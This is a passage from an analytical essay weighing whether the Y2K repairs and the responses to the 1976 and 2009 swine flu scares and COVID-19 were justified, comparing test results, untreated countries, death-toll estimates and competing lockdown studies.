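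Quiggin suspects that Australia's official total of A$12 billion is too high, because the federal government, which was more systematic than most, spent only A$544 million. If much of the total was ordinary modernisation, both the heroic effort that Thomas describes and the waste were smaller than they look.

### What happened when engineers turned the clocks forward

Much of Thomas's case consists of faults that engineers found before 2000. A simple way to look for them was to set a system's clock to the end of 1999 and wait. When Chrysler did this at its Sterling Heights assembly plant in 1997, the security system locked up so that nobody could get in or out, and the time clocks stopped working. In mid-1998 a Swedish nuclear utility reportedly set its reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, and they shut the reactor down.

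The food company Kraft tested 832 of the controllers that run its production machinery. Of these, 83 (about 10%) used dates in some way, and about three of those (4%) had faults that would have appeared in 2000.

These examples vary in quality. Thomas's only source for the reactor example is a website that collected Y2K stories. The Chrysler and Kraft examples come from a 1999 advisory by the International Y2K Cooperation Center, which coordinated national Y2K programmes and wanted people to take the problem seriously. But Chrysler's chairman described the test in his own words, and Kraft's figures are precise and do not make the problem look very serious.

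If nobody had run the tests, Chrysler could have survived a morning of paper time sheets, but a security system that traps people inside a factory would be dangerous in a fire. Reactors that shut themselves down have failed safely, but if several did so on one winter night, the country might run short of electricity. Kraft treated all its controllers as critical because a failure in any one would force it to stop the process and perhaps destroy the food. The three faults it found by testing 832 controllers could therefore have been expensive. Nobody can say whether waiting would have been cheaper without knowing the cost of the tests and of a stopped production line.

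A date fault stopped an aluminium plant on 31 December 1996, three years before the Y2K rollover. The plant's control system subtracted the number of the day from 366. Because 1996 was a leap year, its last day was number 366, so the answer was zero, which the program could not handle. The whole system shut down, damaging equipment. According to the advisory, staff at a sister plant in Tasmania heard about the fault in time to override the same software by hand. The first plant would be a useful untreated comparison for the second, but the advisory places it in Western Australia in one sentence and in New Zealand a few lines later, so the details may not be reliable.

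Failure rates are a better guide to how common the faults were than memorable examples, because people retell the worst ones. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2–3% of embedded chips, the small processors built into machinery and other equipment, to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, test results had lowered the estimate to 0.001%, according to the Senate committee. In a million chips, that is 10 failures instead of 20,000 to 30,000. Kraft's rate was far higher, at about 3,600 per million, probably because a factory controller is much more likely to use dates than the average chip.

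In its final report, the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) conceded that people had too often failed to ask "So what?" when they heard that a system was not ready. A Y2K failure in embedded equipment often meant that the machine would keep running but give managers wrong information. The Center was much surer about ordinary business software, and wrote that many financial and business systems would have stopped completely without repairs. Payroll systems were in more danger than power stations, contrary to the emphasis in the films and magazine covers of 1999.

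### The failures that got through

The repairs were incomplete, so if the danger was real, it should have caused some damage where systems were left unrepaired. In the worst confirmed case, pregnant women in Britain received wrong results from a screening test for Down's syndrome. The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening* reports the findings of an official inquiry.

The test for Down's syndrome combined a blood sample with the mother's age, her weight and the length of the pregnancy. From 4 January to 24 May 2000, software at the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield got the ages wrong. About 4,000 women from nine hospitals took the test in that time, and around 150 of them heard that their risk was low when it was high. Four gave birth to babies with Down's syndrome, and two others decided late in pregnancy to have abortions.

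Thomas's version is right about the cause and the number of women, but wrong on some details. He writes that nine hospitals used the software. According to The Independent's *Down's test anguish for 154 women after error*, no other British hospital used it for this purpose, so the nine must have relied on Sheffield. Thomas also says a health visitor discovered the error after noticing an unusual number of babies with Down's syndrome, but the newspaper reports that a routine audit found it. The audit is more likely, because women took the test between the 14th and 18th weeks of pregnancy, and nearly all of those tested since January would still have been pregnant in May.

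Hospital staff had noticed that the results looked odd, but they assumed that the mix of women being screened had changed. The inquiry blamed overconfidence that the screening service had developed through years of doing well.

Most other failures were trivial. A customer of a New York video shop received a bill for $91,250, the price of renting a film for 100 years. Medicare payments worth $50 million arrived a day late. The Senate committee collected hundreds of such reports from around the world and concluded that none of the failures had caused serious disruption. It could not verify every report or be sure that Y2K had caused the failures.

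Thomas also lists 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States, which sound much worse than the other items. This claim is poorly supported. His source was a news page that has since disappeared, and for the United States, the Senate committee lists only minor glitches at seven nuclear plants, all in systems unrelated to safety, which staff fixed quickly.

A fair account of what the repairs achieved has to subtract the harm some of them caused. When the John Radcliffe Hospital in Oxford upgraded its switchboard for 2000, the system collapsed and left only 69 of 2,300 lines working, The Independent reported. Other hospitals had to stand by to take its emergency patients. At the rollover, the Pentagon could not process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours, which Thomas attributes to a botched Y2K fix.

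### The countries that did little

Quiggin's best evidence in *The Y2K scare* (2005) comes from places that prepared late or hardly at all. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999. Months before the deadline, its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. Quiggin writes that people in eastern Europe almost entirely ignored it. Taskforce 2000, a British body that campaigned for repairs, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around New Year. None of these countries had a serious failure when the date changed.

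This is better evidence than the calm in the United States, because both sides had predicted calm there. John Koskinen, who chaired the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, told Congress in November 1999 that American power, telephone, financial and transport networks would make the transition successfully (International Information Programs, *Y2K Council Chairman Koskinen on Year-end Preparations*, 1999). Forecasts for Italy differed more, and the sceptics' forecasts were more accurate than those of the people issuing travel warnings. But the International Y2K Cooperation Center, which supported the repairs, had been forecasting few serious disruptions anywhere, if any, since September 1999.

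Defenders of the repairs argue that the latecomers had hidden protection, the same problem that weakened the comparison with an untreated group in the earlier calculation. Suppliers corrected their products for all their customers, including those in countries with no Y2K programme. Repairing business software cost $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996, and experts expected the price to pass $4 by 1998, but automated tools brought it down to a few pennies. Late starters could also look up which equipment others had found faulty. The Senate committee adds that multinational companies repaired their foreign branches, that many organisations did more than outsiders realised in the last two months of 1999, and that some simply set their clocks back. The committee says only that these factors may have helped, and it did not try to measure them.

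Spending figures partly support the defenders. The Cooperation Center divided each country's Y2K spending by its number of telephone lines, a rough substitute for its number of computers, and got $195 per line in the United States and $97 in Italy. Italy therefore spent at about half the American rate, which is clearly more than the "little or nothing" that Quiggin attributes to the countries of Europe.

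However, those figures cover only 1999. By then the Americans had done most of their work, while Italy was just starting. If IDC's estimate of $134 billion for the whole American effort is right, the United States spent about $780 per line. If Italy spent nearly all its money in 1999, the United States outspent it by about eight to one per line. But the price of repairs had fallen by far more than a factor of eight, so Italy could in principle have bought as much repair for an eighth of the money. Nobody can tell how well protected Italy was from the spending alone.

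Bulgaria is a better test. The Center's figures range from $318 per line in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria, which is about as close as Y2K offers to a country that made no repairs. The Senate committee's list has a single entry for Bulgaria, for internet servers that were unavailable shortly after midnight. Italy's entry is longer: court computers failed in Naples and Venice, a court in Bari lost its 1999 data, and 20 small towns reported problems. Bulgaria presumably had fewer old computers to go wrong, and it could still use other countries' patches. But if unrepaired computers could have brought down a modern country's electricity or telephones, Bulgaria is one of the places where it should have happened.

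Under-reporting was common, but it cannot explain why no disaster was reported, because governments could not have hidden a failure as large as a national power cut, even if they kept quiet about smaller ones such as payroll errors. The Senate committee counted 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, that officially reported no incidents although reliable news services had reported some. Senator Bob Bennett, who chaired the committee, said that many people abroad had been too embarrassed to talk about their problems, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*.

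Quiggin has two answers to the argument that Italy was free-riding. First, supporters of the repairs had insisted that engineers must check vast numbers of devices one by one, and checking devices in one country does not fix those in another. This is a fair reply to the scare about embedded chips, but it is weaker for software that thousands of firms had bought from the same supplier, since one patch could repair every copy.

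His second answer is that if free-riding worked so well, Australia should have done it too. With hindsight, Australia could have saved money by waiting. But the big computer users could not all have waited, because somebody had to pay for the tools and find the faults. Waiting was also riskier than it now appears, since in 1996 the experts expected repairs to become more expensive soon.

### Small firms, and a survey done before midnight

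Small firms in the countries that prepared most offer another comparison. Many had done nothing, yet they reopened in January with few problems. The President's Council tried to explain this in its final report of March 2000, which Quiggin quotes, by pointing out that firms tend not to report problems they can fix quickly. Surveys before the rollover had found that over 70% of companies had already had Y2K glitches, and the public had heard about almost none of them. The Council took this to show that people could fix most Y2K problems without inconveniencing anybody.

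Quiggin builds on that explanation because it describes fix on failure, the approach of repairing faults only when something breaks. He argues that if this worked for millions of small firms, it would also have worked for the great majority of systems in large firms and government agencies. He makes an exception for a few essential systems that must respond continuously, such as an aircraft's navigation computer.

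Ross Anderson, a computer security expert at Cambridge, avoided any accusation of hindsight by publishing his findings three weeks before the deadline. *The Millennium Bug* (Anderson, 1999) reports a survey of Cambridge University, whose roughly 150 departments, institutes and colleges run everything from hotel services to particle accelerators. Anderson had not started out as a sceptic. In 1996 he bought a secluded house with a wood stove and a well, partly because of Y2K, and in 1998 he told colleagues that there was perhaps a 5% chance of serious national disruption.

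The survey found that most systems were fine. Most of the faulty ones were personal computers that needed somebody to reset the date in January. Some devices would print a wrong date that nobody would use. Other equipment needed patching or replacement, including several laboratory instruments, two door-entry systems and three burglar alarms. Anderson concluded that none of the bugs found so far would have had a serious effect on the university, even if everyone had ignored them until January.

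He also found departments taking advantage of the situation. Some asked to replace the same models of computer that others planned to fix by resetting the date, and one wanted a new microwave oven for its staff room.

The survey is strong evidence about small and medium-sized organisations, but weaker evidence about hospitals and banks. Anderson thought that some risks to the economy and to public safety remained. The manufacturers of the university's most expensive scanners had also already supplied patches, so he was not surveying only unrepaired systems.

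### Was the quiet of 1999 a sign?

Quiggin argues that people could have predicted that little would go wrong in 2000. Failures could appear earlier because many programs use future dates, such as the end of a loan, and many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999. Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would occur in 1999. (Quiggin's later essay *Y2K* puts the figure at around 30% for all the years before 2000.) On Gartner's estimate, 2000 should have brought about twice as many failures as 1999. Nobody reported a failure of a critical system in 1999, so the estimate implied that there would be none in 2000 either.

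Thomas reasoned in much the same way at the time. He told Columbia Engineering, which collected the memories of people involved, that by late 1999 he was fairly confident because there had not been a large and growing number of failures, though he still filled the baths in his house with water.

The inference is good, but it has limits. Suppose each critical failure had an independent 35% chance of occurring in 1999. If ten were coming, the chance of seeing none that year would be 0.65 to the tenth power, or about 1%. If three were coming, it would be 27%. A quiet 1999 therefore made a large number of critical failures very unlikely, but it did not rule out a few.

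It was also less informative about machinery than about office software. A controller that only needs today's date should not fail before midnight on 31 December, and Gartner's own chart of expected failures showed a separate spike for embedded systems. Quiggin also argues that sensible engineers would not have made machines rely on the correct date, because changing a machine's battery would then stop it, but the controllers at Kraft and the aluminium plant were built that way.

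The quiet of 1999 is also limited as evidence that the repairs were wasteful. Most companies had aimed to finish their repairs by the end of 1998, so the quiet came partly from systems that had already been fixed. A well-prepared bank could conclude from it that no more work was needed, but not that the earlier work had been unnecessary. IDC estimated that Americans spent $134 billion on Y2K, only $34 billion of it in 1999. Even if everyone had accepted Quiggin's argument on the first day of that year, it would have been too late to save the other three-quarters.

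### Why nobody could be blamed for spending too much

Quiggin argues that individual incentives discouraged people from objecting to the work, even if much of it was unnecessary. A manager who recommended fixing systems only if they failed would get modest credit for saving money if all went well, and the blame if anything broke. A manager who recommended checking everything was safe either way. Any calm that followed could be credited to the checks even if they had been unnecessary, which is the reverse of the preparedness paradox.

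Lawsuits made the imbalance worse. American juries tend to be hard on firms that knowingly took a small risk. Australia and Britain have similar legal traditions, which Quiggin uses to explain why, in his view, only English-speaking countries panicked. The spending figures do not fit this explanation well. Sweden spent more per telephone line in 1999 than the United States did, and the Senate committee mentions analysts who believed Denmark and the Netherlands had matched American spending per person.

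Quiggin's account of blame is convincing for the last few years before the deadline, but in earlier years the incentives favored putting off repairs. Peter de Jager, who later became the best-known campaigner for repairs, told Columbia Engineering that he had noticed the fault as a young computer operator in 1978. His boss asked why he was worrying about something 22 years away and said somebody would fix it by then.

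Anderson saw something similar in 1986 at a bank that was about to install new accounting software with two-digit years. His manager warned that the bank could use the system for at most four years before having to start removing it. Senior executives were furious because the board had already approved the plan. The manager resigned, and the bank eventually spent a fortune on the problem.

The same fault therefore led to too little action when repairs would have been cheap, and probably too much when they were expensive. In 1986 the people in charge would have paid for preparations that benefited their successors. By 1998 auditors were asking questions, and the people who would be blamed for a failure were still in their jobs.

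These incentives make the size of the effort weak evidence of danger. They don't show that any particular repair was unnecessary, since people with a selfish reason to fix a system may be fixing one that is really broken. De Jager argues that firms would never have spent billions because of "a really scary essay", and did so only because they tested their systems and found that he was right. His argument is persuasive for a bank that had tested its own programs, but much less so for a firm whose auditor or supplier had insisted on repairs.

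### Different answers for different systems

The official verdicts were favourable. The Senate committee judged the spending justified because the evidence in 1998 and early 1999 made the risks of doing nothing look too dire for a smaller effort. That is a reasonable defence of the decision, but it doesn't show that the repairs worked, and the committee had spent two years urging people to make them. In February 1999 the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem (1999) had also admitted that it could not predict what would happen, because "The data simply does not exist."

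A single verdict on Y2K would have to average over systems that had almost nothing in common except a date.

| Type of system | What would probably have happened without repairs | Was it worth acting in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Large financial and administrative systems | Many would have stopped or produced wrong results, for an unknown length of time | Yes |
| Medical and safety calculations | Some errors would have harmed people before anyone noticed | Yes, even in small organisations |
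| Factory controllers and other embedded systems | A few would have stopped a process, while most would have carried on | Yes for testing the critical ones, no for replacing everything |
| Electricity and telephone networks | Local faults, with little sign that whole networks would have collapsed | Yes for checking, because the possible loss was so large |
| Office computers and most small firms | Wrong dates and some lost working hours | Mostly no |

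Thomas and Quiggin disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Thomas accepts that suppliers, consultants and headline writers exaggerated the threat, and that systems depended on one another less than people had feared. In replies to readers of his later essay, Quiggin agrees that the repairs succeeded in large organisations whose critical systems needed correct dates, but he objects that everyone else received the same advice. He was then on the board of a government body that mainly produced reports, and the recommended precautions covered even its microwave ovens.

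They still disagree about where to draw the line, and judging by the Sheffield case, Quiggin seems to draw it in the wrong place. He would have repaired in advance only critical systems that had to respond continuously. Unlike an aircraft's navigation computer, the Down's syndrome software could have been out of use for a day, so his rule would have left it to be fixed on failure. But it kept running after it failed, and nobody noticed the fault for more than four months. A better rule is to ask whether people would notice a failure before it did irreversible harm. A cash register that might freeze could then be left until it failed, but software that calculates medical risk should be repaired in advance because its errors can go unnoticed.

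Nobody can settle Quiggin's central claim, that most of the spending was a waste, without knowing how much money went to each type of system in the table. The published totals divide the money by country instead. He is probably wrong if most of it went on bank and government software, but probably right if most of it went on office equipment and devices without clocks.

Loeb thinks that arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), like those about Y2K, focus too much on the end of the world and too little on how ordinary services come to depend on a technology. Two-digit years were a sensible way to save money, but they became dangerous once they were standard and the computers that used them had spread into banks, hospitals and power companies. By 1999 even people who never touched a computer relied on them. Loeb expects that people who refuse to use AI will likewise come to depend on it.

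Y2K holds up as a warning about dependence whether or not most of the repairs were necessary. It is less useful as a guide to how such problems end, because everyone knew what the fault was and when it would occur, and a repaired program could not develop it again in a new form. The fact that catastrophic predictions about Y2K were wrong also doesn't show that catastrophic predictions about AI are wrong. The evidence against a Y2K collapse came from test results and from countries like Bulgaria, and it concerns only how computers handle dates.

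### The evaluation that nobody did

Quiggin's complaint about how governments reviewed the work afterwards is hard to dispute. Australia accounted for its A$12 billion programme in a 17-page report that did not compare costs and benefits. In the United States, the final report of the President's Council ran to about 30 pages, mostly about the Council's own activities. By comparison, the inquiry into one faulty program in Sheffield ran to 112 pages. The British government published a longer review, *Modernising Government in Action*, but its subtitle, "Realising the Benefits of Y2K", suggests that the government took the benefits for granted. De Jager, who disagrees with Quiggin about nearly everything else, also says that no one has yet looked at Y2K honestly.

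Few people wanted an evaluation. Those who had run the programmes had already declared success, and those who had paid for them did not want to hear that they had overspent. The Senate committee disbanded on 29 February 2000, and the Cooperation Center planned to close the next day.

This was a missed opportunity, because Y2K was one of the few averted disasters that people could have tested afterwards. The old software could still run on spare computers, whereas nobody can observe what would have happened to the atmosphere without the Montreal Protocol. In the spring of 2000, investigators could have taken a random sample of organisations, restored their unrepaired software from backups, set the clocks to 1 January and recorded what broke and how long it took to fix. This would have cost a tiny fraction of what the repairs did. It would have missed failures that spread from one organisation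 to another, but it could have shown how many banks would have been unable to open.

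## Were pandemic warnings and countermeasures justified?

Pandemic warnings are hard to judge because nobody can rerun an epidemic without the precautions. Judgments have to rely on outbreaks that happened once, and what those show varies widely. A swine flu virus that alarmed American officials in 1976 disappeared. Another, in 2009, spread around the world but killed far fewer people than governments had planned for. COVID-19 killed millions, though fewer than some models had projected if everyone carried on as normal.

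### 1976: a vaccine for a pandemic that never came

In January 1976, flu broke out at Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey. One recruit refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. Most of the sick had that winter's ordinary strain, but the dead man and a few others had a virus resembling the one blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans. Blood tests suggested that as many as 500 recruits had caught it, and hardly anyone under 50 had any immunity. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), written at the request of a later health secretary, reconstructs what officials did next.

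The Center for Disease Control (CDC) met its outside advisers on 10 March. Edwin Kilbourne, a leading flu researcher, thought a pandemic very likely. Most of the others privately put the chance between 2% and 20%, but nobody gave a number at the meeting. David Sencer, the CDC's director, then wrote a memo that called a pandemic a "strong possibility". On 15 March the health secretary, David Mathews, asked for the probability, and an official told him it was unknown. Later that morning Mathews told the budget director, as if a pandemic were certain, that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans that year. No new evidence had arrived since the advisers met.

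President Ford announced a programme to vaccinate the whole population, and Congress voted $135 million for it. Injections began on 1 October, after delays over children's doses and over who would pay if the vaccine hurt anyone. By mid-December more than 40 million people had been vaccinated, twice as many as in any earlier flu season. By then doctors had noticed cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that causes paralysis and sometimes death, among the vaccinated. Vaccinated people seemed to be about eleven times as likely as others to develop it. The risk was still small, at roughly 1 in 105,000, with a 1 in 2 million risk of death. Across 40 million people, that comes to about 380 cases and 20 deaths, but History News Network's *Fear of a Swine Flu Epidemic in 1976 Offers Some Lessons* reports several hundred cases and more than 30 deaths. Officials stopped the programme on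 16 December, because even a rare side effect was hard to justify when there was no swine flu to prevent.

The vaccine cannot be the reason there was no swine flu pandemic. The virus had vanished from Fort Dix months before anyone was vaccinated. It did not appear abroad, where hardly anyone was vaccinated against it, even during the southern hemisphere's winter. Some small US states vaccinated 80% of their adults and other places no more than 10%, but the places with low coverage had no outbreaks either. Almost no children were vaccinated, although they usually spread flu the most, because there was only enough of the right vaccine for one child in twelve. Doctors found only one case all autumn that they could not trace directly to pigs.

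The virus may have died out because it did not spread easily enough. The review *Estimates of the reproduction number for seasonal, pandemic, and zoonotic influenza* puts the figure for the Fort Dix outbreak at 1.2, meaning that each infected recruit infected 1.2 others on average. An outbreak shrinks once that number falls below 1. If the virus could barely sustain itself among recruits sleeping in crowded barracks, it would probably have died out in an ordinary town, which makes this scare closer than most to a proven false alarm.

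### Was it reasonable to vaccinate anyway?

Precautions can be justified even if the alarm proves false, just as fire insurance can be worth buying even if there is never a fire. Given what people knew in March, making the vaccine was a good bet. Suppose that a pandemic would have been as bad as the one in 1957, which killed about 70,000 Americans, and that vaccinating everyone in time would have prevented 70% of the deaths, or 49,000. At the advisers' lowest odds of a pandemic, 2%, the vaccine would have saved 980 lives on average, and the $135 million budget works out at about $140,000 per life. At 20%, it would have saved 9,800 lives at about $14,000 each. Even after adjusting for inflation, both figures are far below what American regulators now accept as the price of preventing a death. Nobody foresaw the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, but including it would have added only about 107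 deaths if the whole population of 213 million had been vaccinated.

Starting to inject the vaccine in October was a separate and much closer decision. Russell Alexander, one of the CDC's advisers, had suggested in March that the government might make the vaccine, store it and wait to see whether the virus reappeared. He asked what evidence would make officials switch from vaccinating to stockpiling, but nobody answered.

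By October no pandemic had appeared, which was some evidence that none was coming. Suppose an adviser had put the chance of a pandemic at 10%, and thought that a real one would have an 80% chance of appearing somewhere in the world by the end of September. Out of 1,000 such scares, 900 would be false alarms and 100 would be real, but 20 of the real ones would not have appeared yet. The chance of a pandemic would therefore have dropped to 20 in 920, or about 2%. Vaccinating everyone would now save 1,065 lives on average. If a stockpile could have saved two-thirds of those lives, vaccinating at once would have saved only about 355 more, against 107 deaths from the side effect. For an adviser who had started at 2%, vaccinating at once would have saved only about 66 more lives than a stockpile, fewer than the side effect would have killed.

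The answer depends on how fast health workers could have vaccinated people from a stockpile. Sencer's staff thought stockpiling would be hopeless, because air travel would spread the virus within days and the vaccine took two weeks to work. Kilbourne (2006), in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, still defended immediate vaccination thirty years later. But one state health commissioner told Neustadt and Fineberg that his staff could, in six weeks, have vaccinated everyone they could ever reach. The CDC's written case against waiting assumed that clinics would close on Sundays, which seems a strange assumption for a national emergency.

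Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, argue that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact than to underreact. Sencer's advisers had reasoned similarly. One described the choice as a grid of four outcomes, in which public health suffered avoidable harm only if a pandemic came and there was no programme. The grid left out harm from the vaccine itself. Neustadt and Fineberg argue in the final chapter of their book, also titled *Reflections*, that officials should have separated manufacture from injection at the start and set a trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size. That seems right. Vaccinating in October may have been defensible, but nobody with the power to stop it had worked out whether it was.

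### 2009: a real pandemic, milder than feared

More than thirty years later, Harvey Fineberg judged the response to another swine flu. A new H1N1 virus appeared in North America in the spring of 2009, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic on 11 June. A year later, Flynn's report for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010), accused WHO and national governments of distorting public health priorities. The Assembly, a body of national parliamentarians separate from the European Union, agreed. Its resolution referred to "overwhelming evidence that the seriousness of the pandemic was vastly overrated by WHO", as Manufacturing Chemist's *PACE calls for changes based on H1N1 pandemic review* (2010) reports. Members also suspected that drug companies had influenced the decisions.

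WHO had meanwhile set up a review committee chaired by Fineberg. *Committee Nears Final Review Of WHO Performance On H1N1 Pandemic* (Saez, 2011) reported that the committee's preliminary findings cleared WHO of malfeasance. The final report, WHO's *Strengthening response to pandemics and other public-health emergencies* (2011), found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced WHO's advice. But the committee criticised WHO for keeping the names of its emergency advisers secret and for having no consistent way to describe a pandemic's severity.

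The second criticism explains much of the quarrel. WHO's alert levels measured how far a virus had spread, so a mild virus and a deadly one could trigger the same declaration. Two Canadian doctors quoted by Inside Story blamed the "ballyhoo" on rigid plans and a changed definition of a pandemic, and rejected the idea of a conspiracy. WHO was right that the virus would spread around the world, but many people associated the word "pandemic" with the 1918 flu.

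Planning figures had a similar effect. In July 2009 the British government told hospitals to prepare for up to 65,000 deaths in a reasonable worst case. It cut the figure to 19,000 in September and to 1,000 in October, and 457 people eventually died. A worst case is not a forecast, and the government lowered it as evidence came in, which American officials did not do in 1976. But the first figure was easy to mock because it was about 140 times the actual toll.

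The Assembly was also judging the pandemic by a death count that was far too low. *Heading off the next pandemic*, an article from the period, includes a table that lists 18,500 deaths worldwide for this pandemic and a million or more for each earlier one. The same table lists up to 18,300 deaths in the United States alone. The United States has under 5% of the world's people, so it is very unlikely to have had nearly all the deaths. The worldwide figure included only patients with laboratory-confirmed infections, whereas the figures for earlier pandemics were estimates of all deaths.

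Later researchers estimated the 2009 death toll in the same way. In *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* in 2012, Fatimah Dawood and colleagues put it at about 284,000 in the first year (range 152,000 to 575,000). Lone Simonsen and colleagues estimated in 2013 that between 123,000 and 203,000 people had died of respiratory illness in the last nine months of 2009. That is about the toll of an ordinary flu season, but most of the dead were under 65, whereas seasonal flu mainly kills older people. By these estimates, the pandemic was at least six times as deadly as it looked in 2010, but still far less deadly than those of 1918 and 1957.

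In most countries, the vaccine arrived too late to explain why the 2009 flu pandemic was mild. Researchers at the CDC estimated that it prevented 200 to 500 deaths in the United States, where the pandemic killed about 12,000 people. The virus was less lethal than people had feared, and many older people already had some immunity to it. Using the preparedness paradox to defend the 2009 response therefore credits the response for the mildness of the virus.

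### Report 9, a forecast for a country that did nothing

Arguments about COVID-19 often conflate three claims: that the virus was dangerous, that reducing contact between people cut deaths, and that legal orders caused that reduction in contact. The evidence is much stronger for the first two than for the third.

On 16 March 2020 a team at Imperial College London led by Neil Ferguson published Report 9, the source of the figure of half a million deaths that Boudry discusses. The team calculated that COVID-19 would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if governments imposed no controls and nobody changed their behaviour. The team called this scenario unlikely. They also projected about 250,000 British deaths under a milder policy of isolating the sick and shielding the old, and far fewer if the country suppressed the virus by cutting contact across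 the whole population. Britain announced a lockdown a week after the report was published.

Report 9 was thus a set of conditional forecasts. On 25 March Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that deaths were now unlikely to exceed 20,000. He had only moved from the forecast for doing nothing, which was 500,000 deaths, to the forecast for a lockdown, but commentators on both sides of the Atlantic said he had cut his prediction. Others have since judged the half-million figure by the number of people who died, which is the mistake Boudry warned against.

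Ferguson's clearest error that month was to forecast far too few deaths. His figure of 20,000 can be checked because the lockdown it assumed did happen, and about 48,000 people died in the first wave in England alone.

Antibody surveys offer an indirect test of the half-million figure. They found that about 6% of adults in England had been infected by the summer of 2020. If 6% infected meant 48,000 deaths, then 81% infected, the share that Report 9 expected in an uncontrolled epidemic, would mean about 650,000 in England. This calculation is crude, because the virus had got into care homes early, some people's antibodies had already faded, and doctors were learning to treat the disease better. But even half that estimate is more than 300,000 deaths, and the calculation does not depend on Imperial's model of how the virus spreads. The actual death toll also shows that the danger was real.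 NDTV reported in 2025 that the UK had over 235,000 deaths involving COVID-19 by the end of 2023, despite lockdowns and vaccines.

Later data were also consistent with one part of the model. Ferguson told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that, in retrospect, infections had been doubling every 3.7 to 4.2 days in mid-March, which was within the range Report 9 had explored.

### Three million lives or six thousand

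In June 2020 Seth Flaxman and colleagues, most of them also at Imperial, estimated in *Nature* that measures in eleven European countries had averted about 3.1 million deaths by 4 May. They used recorded deaths to estimate the number of infections several weeks earlier, and from that the average number of people each patient infected. That average fell below 1 in all eleven countries. Using a model, they attributed the fall to five kinds of government action, such as closing schools, and most of it to lockdowns, which they estimated reduced transmission by 81%. They then ran the model again with transmission held at its original level and counted the extra deaths.

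A rough calculation gives almost the same answer. The eleven countries had about 375 million people. If the virus had infected nearly all of them and killed just under 1%, about 3 million would have died. So the headline figure mostly reflects how deadly the virus was and how far it would have spread if nobody reacted. Flaxman and colleagues acknowledged that people would have changed their behaviour anyway as deaths rose, and called the scenario without measures illustrative. News reports mostly left that out and said that lockdowns had saved three million lives.

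The more serious objection is that the model let transmission change only on the dates when governments acted. If people had begun to stay at home voluntarily a week before a lockdown, the model had to attribute the resulting fall to some official measure. Kristian Soltesz and colleagues, also in *Nature*, used Sweden to show the problem. Sweden never had a lockdown, but transmission fell there too. The model accounted for this by assigning a huge effect to Sweden's ban on public events, although similar bans had almost no effect in the other ten countries.

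In 2021, Vincent Chin and colleagues applied a second Imperial model to European countries. It used data on people's movements instead of the dates of government measures. In this model, lockdowns had little or no benefit because transmission was already very low when they began. The model also fitted the data better than the first. Chin and colleagues concluded that estimates of lockdowns' effects depend heavily on the choice of model.

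None of this casts doubt on the fall in transmission. Only about 4% of people in the eleven countries had been infected by early May, so immunity cannot explain it, and spring weather does not normally cut the spread of a respiratory virus by three-quarters in a few weeks. Flu provides a separate check. In Australia, Chile and South Africa, laboratories usually find the flu virus in about 14% of the samples they test in the southern winter. From April to July 2020 they found it in 51 of 83,307 samples. Border closures and masks contributed, and infection with one virus may partly protect against another. But it is very unlikely that flu nearly vanished from three continents in the same months for reasons unrelated to people keeping apart. Reducing contact prevented infections and, because Covid was so dangerous, it also prevented deaths.

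Estimates of how much the law contributed vary widely. The economists Jonas Herby, Lars Jonung and Steve Hanke combined the results of 22 studies and concluded that lockdowns in the spring of 2020 had reduced COVID-19 deaths by about 3.2%, or some 6,000 deaths across Europe. That is about one five-hundredth of Flaxman's total.

Critics raised several objections to the analysis. It counted any compulsory measure as a lockdown, even a mask rule. In its first version, a single study dominated the weighted average, and one of that study's authors objected to how the economists had used it. The analysis also left out studies based on epidemic models. The economists excluded them because the result can be built into such models' assumptions, but this removed most of the work by epidemiologists.

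Most of the included studies have a harder problem, which is that governments often imposed the strictest rules where the outbreak was worst. Comparing strict and lenient places can then make the rules look useless or even harmful, just as comparing hospital patients with people outside hospital would make hospitals appear to cause deaths. Researchers try to adjust for this, but they rarely know how many infections there were on the day a government decided to act. The 3% estimate is therefore much less certain than it appears.

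The two estimates also have different baselines. Flaxman and colleagues compared Europe with a hypothetical Europe in which nobody did anything. Herby, Jonung and Hanke compared strict rules with looser ones, in places where nearly everyone was already frightened. Both could be roughly right if most of the reduction in contact would have happened without compulsion.

### How much people did without orders

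There is good evidence that people cut their visits to businesses largely by choice. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson, economists at the University of Chicago, used phone data to track visits to more than two million American businesses, and compared neighbouring areas that had different rules. Visits fell by 60 percentage points, and legal orders accounted for only 7 of those points.

This is one of the more convincing results in the literature, because neighbouring areas tend to have similar outbreaks and similar news. But it probably understates the effect of orders. A lockdown in one county may frighten people in the next, and a count of customers leaves out office workers whose employers would have made them come in if the law had allowed it. The caution was also only partly spontaneous, since people stayed at home after hearing warnings from officials and scientists. A warning that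 persuades people to keep apart prevents deaths even if no law follows.

If lockdown orders barely changed what people did, they cannot have caused most of the economic damage. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (Wood, Wit and colleagues, 2024) roughly calculates whether Britain's measures were worth it. It subtracts recorded deaths from Report 9's half a million to get at most 300,000 lives saved, or 3 million years of life. Dividing £1 trillion in borrowing and lost output by those years gives about £330,000 per year of life, more than ten times what the health service normally accepts for a new drug.

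That figure is less damning than it appears because the measures did not cause the whole loss. Wood and colleagues accept that some of the harm would have followed from any response, and a Britain with half a million dead and overwhelmed hospitals would not have had a normal economy. The same calculation for legal orders should count only the lives the orders saved and the damage they caused, but nobody knows either number well. School closures are the clearest case of harm caused by the law, since most children would otherwise have kept going to school.

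### Sweden, claimed by both sides

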